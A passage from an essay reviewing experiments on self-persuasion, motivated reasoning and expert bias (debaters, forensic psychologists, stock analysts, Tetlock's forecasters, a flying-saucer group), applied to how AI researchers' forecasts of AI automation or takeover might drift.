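In one debate, the proposition had to argue that the European Union should not have introduced freedom of movement. Debaters estimated the probability that factual statements were true. Some statements, if true, would help the proposition, such as that more than 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Others would help the opposition, such as that a much-cited academic article had found that immigration raised British wages. For those, Schwardmann and colleagues subtracted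 the estimate from 100, so a higher score always meant a belief more convenient for the proposition.

The debaters also estimated the probability that the proposition would win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. This measured their confidence in the proposition's case rather than in their own skill. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, in this case a group that campaigns for free movement.

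For the two probability questions, debaters could win a prize, and their chance of winning depended on their accuracy. If R is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and r is the debater's answer in per cent, the chance of winning was

1 − (R − r/100)².

Under this rule, people do best by giving their honest probability. Someone who believes a statement is 63% likely to be true has a 76.7% chance of winning if she answers 63, 69.9% if she answers 89, and 68.9% if she answers 35.

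This design rules out several explanations that weaken the earlier experiments. Selection can't explain a difference between the two sides, because nobody chose a side. Debaters knew the draw was random, so they had no reason to think the organisers had given them the stronger case. A debater who drew the proposition learned nothing about the survey that her opponents didn't know. Dissonance and self-perception theories both predict little change here, because the assignment fully explains why someone argued for a motion.

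### How far the debaters moved

At the start of each competition, the debaters who would argue for a motion and those who would argue against it held almost identical beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs had moved apart.

| Measure | Gap between the sides before the debate | Same gap in standard deviations | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 percentage points | 0.26 | 5.1 points |
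| Confidence that the proposition would win elsewhere | 5.9 percentage points | 0.23 | 7.9 points (online only) |
| Money for a charity on the proposition's side | 0.10 of a step on a nine-step scale | 0.05 | 0.20 of a step |

The gap in donations before the debate could easily be due to chance, but the other two gaps are probably not. The 95% interval for the gap in factual beliefs runs from about 5 to 9 points. About a fifth of the debaters who answered a question about the purpose of the research guessed that it was about self-persuasion. Excluding them changed the results little, so the results are unlikely to come from debaters trying to please the researchers.

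These gaps are between people who argued opposite sides, but for belief drift the more relevant comparison is with people who argued neither. At the online competitions, adjudicators answered the same factual questions and averaged 54.6%, compared with 60.5% for the proposition and 51.5% for the opposition. Each side had therefore moved about 3 to 6 points from the neutral group. Halving the overall effect in the table to estimate one side's shift would give about 0.13 standard deviations, half the size of the essay effect in the 39-laboratory replication. Self-persuasion could also explain that essay effect.

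The effect also depended on the motion. The gap in factual beliefs was 0.45 standard deviations for the motion on freedom of movement, 0.83 for one on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, and −0.28 for one on seizing empty homes during a housing shortage, where debaters' beliefs moved slightly against their own side. Only about 120 debaters answered for each motion, so these figures are rough, but the effect varied more between motions than chance would explain. Motions with a large effect on factual beliefs did not reliably have a large effect on confidence. The average over these 19 motions is therefore a poor guide to the effect of debating a new one, such as a motion on AI takeover.

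### Experience, prizes and an hour of opposition

The debaters resemble professional researchers more than the students in most earlier experiments do, and they were less affected. Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with seven laboratory experiments in which people had to persuade others or negotiate. Those experiments had an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations. The debaters' average across all three measures was 0.18, about 21% of the laboratory average. Without the weak result for charities, the two measures of belief alone would give 28%.

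Expertise may explain some of the difference, but laboratory researchers can also pick topics on which people are easily swayed, and journals may be more likely to publish large effects. When another team repeated one of the seven experiments, a negotiation over an imaginary lawsuit, the effects were about half as large.

Schwardmann and colleagues also compared debaters by experience. The gap in factual beliefs was 10.0 points among less experienced debaters and 4.1 among more experienced ones. The gap differed by a similar amount between debaters who had done well at past tournaments and the rest. But the gap in confidence was about 6 points regardless of experience. The confidence measure is closer to an AI forecast, because it gives the probability of a future event that the forecaster can't influence. The researchers also couldn't assign experience, and people who are easily persuaded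 by their own arguments may give up debating sooner.

At the online competitions, randomly chosen questions carried a prize of 50 euros and the rest a prize of 5. The larger prize did not reduce the gap in factual beliefs (8.1 points, compared with 7.5). The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 to 5.0 points, but this could have been chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 9-point reduction to a 1-point increase.

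This test is weaker than the tenfold increase in the prize suggests. Under the scoring formula, a debater's chance of winning falls only by the square of the distance between her answer and her honest belief. A shift of 3.5 points lowers her chance by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth 6 cents when the prize is 50 euros. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated a cost of 2 euros by comparing debaters with adjudicators, but the adjudicators may have known more. A debater who sincerely holds the shifted belief also won't realise that it is costing her money.

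An hour of debate did not detectably bring the two sides' beliefs closer together. The gap in factual beliefs shrank by about 2 points and the gap in confidence grew by about 1 point, but chance could explain both changes. The experiment had roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so it could have missed a smaller reduction. The debaters had listened to each other, since they could think of 3.5 arguments for the other side on average after the debate, up from 2.8 before it.

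Debate did seem to reduce a different gap. Left-leaning and right-leaning debaters differed by 4.6 points on facts that suited their politics before the debates, and by 1.4 afterwards. This may be because many of them had just argued against their own politics rather than defending those beliefs. If so, criticism will shift the researcher's beliefs more on subjects where she has no position to defend than on the 2028 scenario.

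Knowing about self-persuasion does not reliably protect people from it either. The adjudicators, many of them experienced debaters, predicted a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, more than the 7.8 points observed online. The debaters belonged to the same community and still showed the effect, although nobody asked them to predict their own bias.

### More arguments for one's own side

Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that self-persuasion comes partly from how people prepare. In the 15 minutes before a debate, debaters thought of, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Concentrating on their own side is a sensible way to prepare, but they then mistakenly judge the motion by the arguments they have found, forgetting that they looked harder on one side.

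Suppose that each argument the researcher thinks of in favour of automation by the end of 2028 multiplies her odds by 1.3, and each argument against divides them by 1.3. A credence of 15% corresponds to odds of 0.15/0.85, or 0.176. If a day of writing a proposal leaves her with one more argument for the scenario than against it, her odds rise to

0.176 × 1.3 = 0.229,

which is a credence of about 19%. She would have found an extra argument for the other side if she had spent the day looking for one, so she should have stayed near 15%.

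This explanation fits the results for confidence better than those for facts. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that the one-sided supply of arguments accounted for 44% of the gap in confidence but only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs, and the true figure for facts could be zero. In the online appendix to *Self-Persuasion* (2022), they report that among debaters on the same side, those with a more one-sided list of arguments were hardly more likely to believe the convenient facts. Even the 44% estimate depends on the assumption that the arguments caused the confidence. Random assignment can't guarantee this, because a debater who happens to like her side may find more arguments for it and feel more confident for that reason alone.

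Beliefs can also change before anyone has made an argument. Greenwald told 50 students that they would each write an essay in favour of either a general or a specialised college education. They first judged whether ten short arguments on the subject were valid, and then gave their opinions. They never wrote the essay, but students who expected to argue for specialised education ended up about 2 points more favourable to it on a 20-point scale than students with the same initial view who expected to argue for general education.

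This may be because of how they judged the arguments. Students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the arguments for it and rejected those against it, while those who expected to defend the opposite view accepted about as many arguments on one side as on the other.

The researcher thinks automation by the end of 2028 is unlikely, so preparing to argue for it may at first make her fairer to arguments she had dismissed too quickly. Some of the resulting rise in her credence could be an improvement. If she later comes to see short timelines as her own view, preparing a talk would be more like the first group's task, and she might become too quick to reject arguments for longer timelines.

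The debaters showed no sign of such an improvement. At the online competitions, they had a 65% to 66% chance of winning the accuracy prize, compared with 69% for the adjudicators. But the two groups may have differed in knowledge, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preparing a case on accuracy.

Another theory is that people deceive themselves because sincere speakers are more convincing. Debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side received slightly higher scores, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

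### Explaining an outcome without defending it

Debaters want to win, but in another group of experiments, people with no side to defend and nothing to gain also came to think an event more likely after explaining or imagining it. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 study in which people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and were asked to explain why a patient might later have done something in particular, such as contributing to the Peace Corps. Participants knew that the event was hypothetical, yet afterwards they thought the patient more likely to do it.

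Imagining an event can be enough to make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. In both experiments, students who also explained the imagined event made much the same predictions as those who only imagined it.

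Carroll suggested that people judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind, and that imagining it once makes it easier to imagine again. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed the experiments and proposed instead that when people explain how something could happen, they temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits the evidence, while neglecting how well other possibilities fit.

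For example, a researcher explaining how AI could automate AI research by the end of 2028 might point out that AI systems can complete longer programming tasks every year. This trend is consistent with automation by 2028 but also with automation in 2033, which her task doesn't require her to notice. On Koehler's account, any task in which people treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it, whether or not they want it to be true.

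### Explaining a second outcome

If the problem is that people neglect alternatives, making them consider one should help. Hirt and Markman tested this on 115 people who followed baseball. Early in the 1993 season, they read scouting reports on the seven teams in one division. Some then explained how the Montreal Expos might finish first, and others explained this and then how a second team might. Finally, everyone estimated the Expos' chance of finishing first.

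| What the fans explained | Average estimate of the Expos' chance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos victory | 69% |
| An Expos victory, then one by the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| An Expos victory, then one by the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| An Expos victory, then one by a team of their own choice | 45% |
| An Expos victory, then one by the Florida Marlins | 64% |

Explaining one outcome raised its estimated probability by 23 percentage points. Explaining a plausible second outcome removed most or all of that increase. Explaining how the Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to do well, might have won made no reliable difference.

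The size of these effects is uncertain because each group had only about 19 people. The 23-point increase is more than one standard deviation, and experiments this small tend to overestimate the effects they find. But Hirt and Markman found the same pattern when they asked 307 students whether a taste for risk makes someone a better firefighter. Compared with students who explained nothing, those who explained why it might help thought the relationship was more positive, and those who explained why it might do harm thought it was more negative. Students who explained two possible relationships gave answers close to those of students who explained nothing.

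In a third experiment, with 548 students, explaining a second outcome reduced bias even when that outcome favoured the same side. Students who explained both a narrow and a large victory by the same football team were less biased towards that team than those who explained only a large victory. Hirt and Markman concluded that people who explain a second outcome are reminded that the result is hard to predict, and then consider further possibilities for themselves.

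Knowledge of the sport gave some protection. Among fans who explained only an Expos victory, those who knew more about baseball gave lower estimates, and students who knew more about football were also less affected. AI researchers know far more about AI than most of these participants knew about sports. But the fans could draw on decades of completed seasons, while nobody has seen AI automate AI research or take control from humans.

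The baseball result seems to conflict with the debates, where an hour of opposing arguments made little difference. But the debaters heard those arguments from opponents they were trying to beat, while the baseball fans had to construct the alternative themselves. Greenwald's students also became more even-handed when they expected to argue for the opposite view. None of these experiments compares the two methods directly, but together they suggest that the researcher would gain more from writing her critics' case than from answering it.

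### Writing takeover scenarios for a living

Suppose a colleague of the researcher writes detailed accounts of how AI systems could seize control from humans, and gives such a takeover a 10% chance. His employer asks him to assume that it has happened by 2035 and to explain how, much like what Hirt and Markman asked the baseball fans to do. If he also wants policymakers to take the danger seriously, he has a debater's reasons to look for the most persuasive version. Either explaining the takeover or arguing for it could raise his estimate, even if he knows the scenario is hypothetical, as participants in the explanation experiments did.

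Writing the scenario could also teach him something. If he had doubted that any workable route to a takeover existed and then found one, he should raise his credence. How much he should raise it depends on whether he would have found a convincing route anyway. Suppose he is 95% likely to produce a convincing scenario if takeover is a serious danger and 80% likely if it is not, because he is good at his job. To keep the example simple, let his 10% stand for the chance that the danger is serious. Finishing the scenario should then raise it to

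(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 11.7%.

Any further rise that doesn't come from what he learned along the way is drift. If all his drafts are convincing, whatever assumptions they start from, he has learned more about his writing skill than about AI.

Adding detail creates a further risk, because each extra step makes the exact story less likely but may make a takeover easier to picture. If his story has five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the whole sequence has only about a 33% chance of happening. His credence in a takeover should cover all the ways one could happen, including those he has not written down, so he can't calculate it from one story.

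The experiments give very different estimates of how far his credence might drift. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 12 points, as in the earlier examples, the debate effect of 0.13 standard deviations would add about 1.6 points, and the baseball fans' effect of more than one standard deviation would add about 14. The fans' task was more like his, but the debate experiment is better evidence of the effect's size because it was larger, preregistered, and used practised arguers who could win money for accuracy. A few points seems a more reasonable guess than 14, although nobody has run either experiment on people who write AI scenarios.

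One precaution follows from the baseball experiment. Before giving a forecast, he could write a second scenario in which equally capable AI systems do not take over, and explain why. The outcome has to seem plausible to him. If he writes about every company voluntarily stopping AI development, and considers this absurd, the exercise is like explaining a Marlins victory in the experiment. A scenario in which companies catch dangerous behaviour early, or in which AI systems fail at a step where he had assumed they would succeed, should work better.

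His employer could test whether he and his colleagues are drifting by tossing a coin to decide who writes about a takeover and who writes about its prevention. Both groups would read the same material and then give anonymous forecasts. Each group might discover sound arguments that the other missed, so the employer should have them exchange scenarios and forecast again. If the difference between their forecasts came only from those arguments, it should shrink considerably, but the debates suggest that much of it might remain.

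### From minutes to years

The debaters prepared for only 15 minutes, while the scenario writer may spend ten years on takeovers, so it matters whether the effect of one session lasts. At the online competitions, 254 debaters answered their original factual questions again on the second day. The gap between the sides was still 4.1 points, about 80% of its size just after the debates. Hirt and Markman cite a 1983 experiment in which the effect of explaining a theory lasted at least a week.

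Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, measured opinions after a longer delay. They randomly assigned 203 students to argue for their own view or the opposite one on divisive subjects such as abortion law. Some debated another student by text chat, and others only wrote down their case. Two to six weeks later, students who had written in favour of the opposite view had moved about 0.78 standard deviations further towards it, or towards the middle, than those who had written in favour of their own. Only 52 students took part in the writing version, and the true difference could be anywhere from 0.27 to 1.29. Among the debaters, the difference after the same period was 0.22 and could have been due to chance. These were opinions about policy, and a shift in them may last longer or shorter than a shift in a forecast,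 which can be corrected by each week's news.

A lasting effect could still be small if it happens only once. For the scenario writer, the important question is whether each new report adds to the last. Suppose that each one adds 1.6 points to his credence and that 80% of the accumulated shift survives until he writes the next. The total then approaches

1.6 / (1 − 0.8) = 8 points,

which would take him from 10% to 18%. If only 20% survives, the total never exceeds 2 points. Both figures assume that the tenth report has as much effect as the first. It might have less, because he has already found the best arguments and imagined the main events. It might have more if he stops considering alternatives altogether. The experiments give a rough idea of the 1.6 but almost none of how much survives between reports, or of whether the later ones still count.

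The factual beliefs of experienced debaters shifted less than half as far as those of beginners, but this may not mean that the effect weakens with time alone. Debaters argue whichever side the organisers give them, so over several years they defend and attack similar policies many times. This gives them practice at building both cases and keeps any one belief from receiving all the support. The scenario writer has spent years practising only one case, so his experience may not protect him in the same way.

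## Experts with a stake in the answer

Unlike debaters, psychologists who testify in court are supposed to be impartial, although the prosecution or the defence usually chooses and pays them. An AI researcher is in a similar position if her funder expects short timelines and someone asks for her honest forecast.

### The same files, two employers

Some American states can keep sex offenders locked up after their prison sentences if a court decides they are still dangerous. Both sides hire experts to assess the risk. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) describes a 2008 study by Daniel Murrie and colleagues that covered 23 such trials in Texas. Prosecution experts scored offenders 1.03 standard deviations higher for psychopathy than defence experts did.

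Selection could explain this gap. Lawyers can look for experts who already agree with them, and experts can turn down work. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that those less in favour of the death penalty were more likely to accept death penalty cases only from the defence or the court. But experts might also come to favour whichever side hires them. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) argued that only a true experiment could separate these explanations.

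They had already run one with two colleagues and published it as *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 psychologists and psychiatrists from 15 states accepted free training in two assessment instruments. In return, they agreed to score case files later for what they thought was a justice agency in another state. Three weeks later, 108 returned for a day's work at $400.

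Each expert first spent 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told a randomly chosen half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. He talked about his side's general view of sex offenders and hinted that more work might follow. The experts then scored the same three real cases, and some also scored a fourth. Ten people had dropped out after the training but before learning which side they would work for, so their absence can't explain a difference between the sides.

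One instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), has a maximum score of 40 and requires judgements of character, such as whether an offender is superficially charming. The other, the Static-99R, has a maximum of 12 and relies mostly on facts such as age and criminal record.

| Instrument | Prosecution scores minus defence scores (d) | Opposing pairs with a large gap in the expected direction |
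|---|---|---|
| PCL-R | 0.55 to 0.85 | 29% |
| Static-99R | 0.14 to 0.42 | 18% to 20% |

A large gap means more than two standard errors of measurement, or about six points on the PCL-R. Scoring error alone would produce a gap that large, with the prosecution's expert giving the higher score, in fewer than 3% of pairs. The PCL-R effect sizes come from the three main cases. The fourth offender showed very few signs of psychopathy, which left little room for scores to differ. At most one of the Static-99R differences was statistically significant.

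Experts on the same side also disagreed widely. In one case, PCL-R scores ranged from about 12 to 35 among the prosecution's experts and from about 17 to 34 among the defence's, according to a forensic psychologist's account of the experiment reprinted in RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013). If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.7 means that a prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly paired defence expert about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if neither side had any influence. The bias would therefore be hard to detect in any one expert's report.

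The experts could not detect the bias in themselves either. When the researchers later asked who was most vulnerable to it, public-sector experts suggested private practitioners, and experienced experts suggested beginners. But neither experience, specialty nor attitude to sex offenders predicted who would be swayed.

### A client's wishes and one's own past

The researchers assigned the sides at random, so lawyers' choice of experts can't explain these results. The participants were also doing the kind of work they did professionally, with instruments they had just trained on. This makes the experiment better evidence about experts than the studies of students' essays or imaginary investments.

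The study is evidence about the influence of a client, however. The psychologists had never seen the files and had no earlier opinions of the offenders to defend. If the lawyer had returned a week later with new files and hired them for the other side, they could have favoured that side without contradicting themselves. The researcher with the 15% credence has already published on the 2028 scenario and hired people to work on it. She would still have those commitments even if she found a funder who did not care what she forecast.

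The experiment is most relevant to her if an employer or funder wants a particular answer. An organisation set up to prepare for short timelines might push forecasts up, and a company that wanted to reassure regulators might push them down. If each side caused half of the gap on the PCL-R, and forecasts have a standard deviation of 12 points, as in the earlier examples, a client would shift her forecast by about 3 to 5 points. The equal split is a guess, because the experiment had no neutral group.

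The experts may also have tried to please the lawyer without changing their private opinions. He had hinted at more work, and nobody paid them for accuracy. The experienced debaters in the self-persuasion experiment could win money by giving their honest probabilities, and their two sides differed by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) looked at experts' reasoning as well as their conclusions. They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany a summary of a child abuse case and told each of them that either the defence, the court or the alleged victim's lawyers had hired them. The three groups did not differ detectably in how credible they found the child's statement, but the defence group put more emphasis on evidence against it than the alleged victim's group did. The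 study had an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small difference in the conclusions.

Half the participants had to use a method from intelligence analysis, in which they listed several hypotheses and compared each piece of evidence with all of them in a table. The method made no detectable difference. Otzipka and Volbert also describe experiments by Sauerland and colleagues in which neither an instruction to consider both sides nor a set of three alternative scenarios reduced the bias. Short told some participants about an expert's duty to be impartial, which did not help either, although that experiment had only 38 participants.

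These results weaken the case for asking the writer of AI takeover scenarios to explain a second outcome, as the baseball fans did. The results may differ because the fans constructed the alternative explanation themselves, whereas Sauerland and colleagues supplied the alternatives, but the fans also had no employer who wanted a particular team to win.

### Psychologists and the results of replications

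Belief drift also depends on how people respond to evidence after forming a view. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) followed 1,096 psychologists who had at least started graduate training. They read summaries of up to three published experiments that other teams were about to repeat with much larger samples. For each experiment, they estimated the effect's size and the probability that it was larger than 0.1 standard deviations. They read the new results 12 to 18 months later and gave new estimates.

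McDiarmid compared their answers with a Bayesian standard, which combines a person's earlier estimate with the new evidence and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. One of McDiarmid's examples is a psychologist whose best guess is an effect of 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.145 to express her uncertainty. She is therefore 85% sure that the effect is larger than 0.1. A replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. The weights are 1/0.145², or about 48, and 1/0.05², or 400, so her new estimate should be

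(48 × 0.25 + 400 × 0.05) / (48 + 400) = 0.07.

Her probability that the effect is larger than 0.1 should fall from 85% to 27%.

A random half of the participants had also predicted how they would respond to various possible results.

| Average probability that the effect was larger than 0.1 | When confidence should have fallen | When confidence should have risen |
|---|---|---|
| Before the replication | 63% | 68% |
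| Own prediction for after it | 31% | 70% |
| Actual answer after it | 28% | 80% |
| Bayesian standard | 5% | 97% |

The psychologists changed their confidence at least as much as they had predicted. The change was about 60% of the Bayesian standard when their confidence should have fallen, and about 40% when it should have risen.

Some of the shortfall may have been reasonable, because the Bayesian standard assumes that the replication tested exactly the same effect as the original experiment, and participants could doubt that. But even those who gave the replication the best possible ratings for quality and similarity fell short. When the results were disappointing, these participants ended at 17% on average, compared with a standard of 4%.

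Participants had also rated how much they wanted each finding to hold up, on a scale from 1 to 5. McDiarmid expected those with a strong preference to resist bad news, but they lowered their probabilities more than others did. This may be because they started out more confident and had more room to lower their probabilities. In an unplanned analysis of people who started out equally confident, each extra point of preference was associated with a final probability about 2 points higher, so someone who strongly wanted the finding to be true would end up about 4 points above someone with no preference. The result was barely statistically significant, and the preferences weren't randomly assigned.

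These stakes were low. A psychologist could want a finding to be true without having worked on it, and she lost nothing by giving it up. So the study is some evidence that experts change their minds when they see clear results, but it provides little evidence about people whose jobs depend on the answer. Participants who considered themselves experts on bias did no better than others. Those who scored higher on a test of intellectual humility, meaning openness to being wrong, did slightly better.

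General reluctance to update is also different from belief drift, because it would affect people working on the 2028 scenario and a comparison group equally. Drift occurs only if the work itself makes people respond differently.

### Analysts who were wrong on their own

Stock analysts come closer to this situation, because they publish forecasts under their own names and then have to revise them. In *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, Beshears and Milkman (2011) used company earnings forecasts made by 6,202 brokerage analysts between 1990 and 2008 to study what analysts did after an unusual forecast turned out to be wrong.

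In their illustration, analyst B expects a company to earn $1.00 per share in the first quarter, as most analysts do, and $4.00 for the whole year. Analyst A is more optimistic and expects $1.10 and $4.40. The company then reports $0.90 for the quarter. A lowers her forecast for the year by 21 cents, to $4.19. Replacing her first-quarter forecast with the reported figure accounts for 20 cents of that, so she has lowered her forecast for the other three quarters by only 1 cent. B lowers his forecast for the year by 16 cents, 10 cents to correct the first quarter and 6 cents because he now expects less from the rest of the year.

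The real analysts behaved in a similar way. Those who had agreed with the consensus moved their forecast for the year by about 0.57 cents for each extra cent by which earnings differed from their own forecast. Analysts who had been one standard deviation away from the consensus, on the wrong side, moved theirs by about 0.38 cents, a third less. Beshears and Milkman took account of the size of each analyst's error and compared the same analyst's revisions for the same company in different quarters, so a permanently stubborn temperament can't explain the result.

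Beshears and Milkman calculated what stubborn analysts' forecasts would have been without the stubbornness, and found that those forecasts would have been more accurate on average. The analysts would have been most accurate if they had responded to the bad news slightly more than their colleagues did. This suggests that private knowledge doesn't explain why they stuck to unusual forecasts, since it should have made the stubborn forecasts more accurate.

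Clients did not seem to reward stubbornness either. Beshears and Milkman linked some of the forecasts to an annual list of top analysts chosen by investors. A typical analyst who had not been on the list before had a 4% chance of appearing on it, and a one-standard-deviation increase in stubbornness reduced this to 3.7%. The penalty is small, but it counts against the idea that analysts stick to bad forecasts because doing so benefits them.

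However, analysts were not randomly assigned to make unusual forecasts, and commitment is only one possible reason for their stubbornness. Beshears and Milkman also suggest that analysts may give too much weight to private information or stay too close to their last forecast. More experienced analysts were no less stubborn than newer ones, even though they had seen earnings reports every three months and, as Lee, Aleksanyan and colleagues point out in *Throwing in the towel*, analysts' mistakes are visible to clients and the media.

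The researcher with the 15% credence could be affected in the same way. Suppose disappointing results from AI companies should lower her credence to 8%, but she responds a third less than she should because she has publicly defended the scenario. Her credence then falls only to about 10%. If a comparison group with no such history falls from 15% to 8%, the 2-point difference is drift, even though her credence has fallen. The difference also matters for her decision, because her project is the better option only if her credence is above about 9%.

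Analysts were stubborn about their published forecasts, whether those were too low or too high. Someone who has publicly predicted that AI will take decades to automate research could likewise be slow to react to rapid progress.

Changing the person in charge may help. Beshears and Milkman describe a study by Staw, Barsade and Koput of 132 California banks over nine years, in which banks tended to write off bad loans after their executives had left. Write-offs did not predict departures, so banks were probably not simply dismissing executives whose loans had failed. New executives had no need to defend loans that somebody else had made.

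### Almost right, or just early

Political events leave more room for interpretation than earnings reports do. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the American psychologist Philip Tetlock described how political experts explained their failed forecasts. He had asked them in advance how likely an event would be if their own view of a country was correct, and how likely if a rival view was correct. Their answers committed them to changing their minds by a particular amount once they knew the outcome.

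For example, suppose an expert is 70% confident in her view of a country. She says that its government has an 80% chance of surviving if she is right and a 40% chance if her rivals are. If the government falls, her confidence in her view should become

(0.70 × 0.20) / (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 44%.

Experts whose forecasts failed usually lowered their confidence by less than their own earlier answers required. Tetlock found that some explained the failure by saying they had been almost right, since a small change in events would have produced the predicted outcome. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power, for example, could point out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others said that they were right about the outcome but wrong about the date, that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, or that the conditions they had attached to the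 forecast had never been met. Some argued that they had made the right mistake, because overestimating a danger was better than underestimating it.

Any of these explanations can be true. An event with an 80% chance of happening fails to happen one time in five, and some predictions are only a year early. But the explanations are suspicious because experts used them mainly when they had been wrong. Experts whose forecasts came true seldom said that they had almost been wrong, even though a narrow success should count against a correct forecast if a near miss counts in favour of a failed one.

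The 2028 scenario allows most of these explanations. If AI has not automated AI research by the end of that year, the researcher could say that it is still coming in 2031, that a shortage of computer chips delayed it, or that warnings like hers persuaded companies to slow down. Whether each excuse is fair depends on what she said beforehand. If she gave automation a 15% chance by the end of 2028 and a 45% chance by the end of 2031, she can reasonably still expect it later. If she said only that it was "coming soon", she can keep claiming she was early, because she never gave a date by which she would be wrong.

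### Clear measures, quick feedback and scores

A clear measure seems to reduce bias. The forensic psychologists were less biased on the Static-99R than on the PCL-R, which left them more to decide. In an experiment by McAuliff and Arter, described by Short, experts also favoured their own side most when the evidence was not obviously flawed, although only 25 experts took part.

But experts can still interpret a clear score in different ways. According to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, a 2014 article by Chevalier and colleagues found signs of bias in how experts reported and explained Static-99R scores. Experts who usually worked for the prosecution were more likely to compare an offender with a high-risk group, which made the same score look more alarming. Nobody had assigned these experts to a side, so part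 of the difference may come from which experts work for which side.

AI forecasters have some clear measures, such as the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. Two researchers who disagree about timelines can agree on this year's figure, but they still have to judge what it implies about automating AI research. That research also requires choosing good questions and recognising when an experiment has gone wrong. Their judgement is more like assessing an offender's character from a file than counting convictions. They may even disagree in 2028 about whether the scenario has happened, unless they agree beforehand on a definition of automation.

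Stock analysts get feedback four times a year and still cling to their mistakes, which suggests that quick feedback offers limited protection. They might do worse without it, but Beshears and Milkman had no comparison group that received no feedback. AI researchers get frequent news about new models but hardly any direct feedback about the events that matter most to them. The 2028 forecast has a single deadline, and a takeover scenario offers even less feedback, because every year without a takeover is compatible with both a low risk and a high risk that comes later.

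Scoring forecasts can make feedback harder to explain away. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, describes two scores that Tetlock used. Calibration measures whether events to which a forecaster gives a 15% chance happen about 15% of the time. Discrimination measures whether she gives high probabilities to things that happen and low probabilities to things that don't. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock listed choosing good forecasters, putting them in teams and training them among the things that had improved accuracy in a later forecasting tournament. These results show that people can get better at forecasting when someone keeps score, but not how the same people would forecast an event on which they had staked their careers.

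Scores also can't reveal a small drift in one person's forecasts. Suppose a researcher's honest view of a certain kind of event is 15%, which is also how often such events happen, but drift makes her say 18%. She would need about 1,200 independent forecasts with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of noticing the error from her record. Asking 1,200 researchers about 2028 wouldn't help, because all their forecasts would concern the same event.

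She can get more from fewer forecasts by copying Tetlock's method. Before new results arrive, she could write down how likely various results would be if automation were coming by the end of 2028, and how likely they would be if it were not. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that AI systems will complete month-long research projects by next summer if automation is coming, and a 20% chance if it is not. If they fail to do so, her 15% should fall to about 8%:

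(0.15 × 0.40) / (0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.80) = 8.1%.

If they succeed, it should rise to about 35%. She could still choose the figures badly, as the psychologists in McDiarmid's study did when they predicted changes that were too small by the Bayesian standard. But a colleague could compare her next forecast with what she had written, and she would have to explain any difference before anyone knew what would happen in 2028.

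## A flying-saucer group after its prophecy failed

Tetlock's political experts usually lost some confidence when their forecasts failed, though less than they should have. Psychologists have long taught a more extreme case, in which failure supposedly strengthened belief. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group that expected flying saucers to rescue it from a flood. Some members had given up a great deal for this belief. If their sacrifices made the belief harder to abandon, years of work on the 2028 scenario could have the same effect on a researcher.

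### The story in the book

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a Chicago suburb, believed that beings from other planets guided her hand to write messages. According to the messages she wrote in 1954, a flood would devastate much of North America on 21 December that year, and saucers would collect believers before it began. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. The three psychologists read about the prophecy in a newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers.

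According to the book, some members left their jobs or studies, and some gave away money or possessions. Laughead lost his post for promoting Martin's teachings. On the evening of 20 December, the group removed every piece of metal from their clothes and waited at Martin's house, but midnight passed without a visitor. Before dawn, Martin wrote down a new message, which said that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had turned away most reporters now telephoned the newspapers themselves.

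Festinger and his colleagues had expected something like this. They named five conditions under which a failed prediction should increase people's fervour:

1. They believe the prediction deeply, and it affects how they behave.
2. They have committed themselves by doing something important that is hard to undo.
3. The prediction is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Events do refute it, and the believers know this.
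5. They have the support of other believers.

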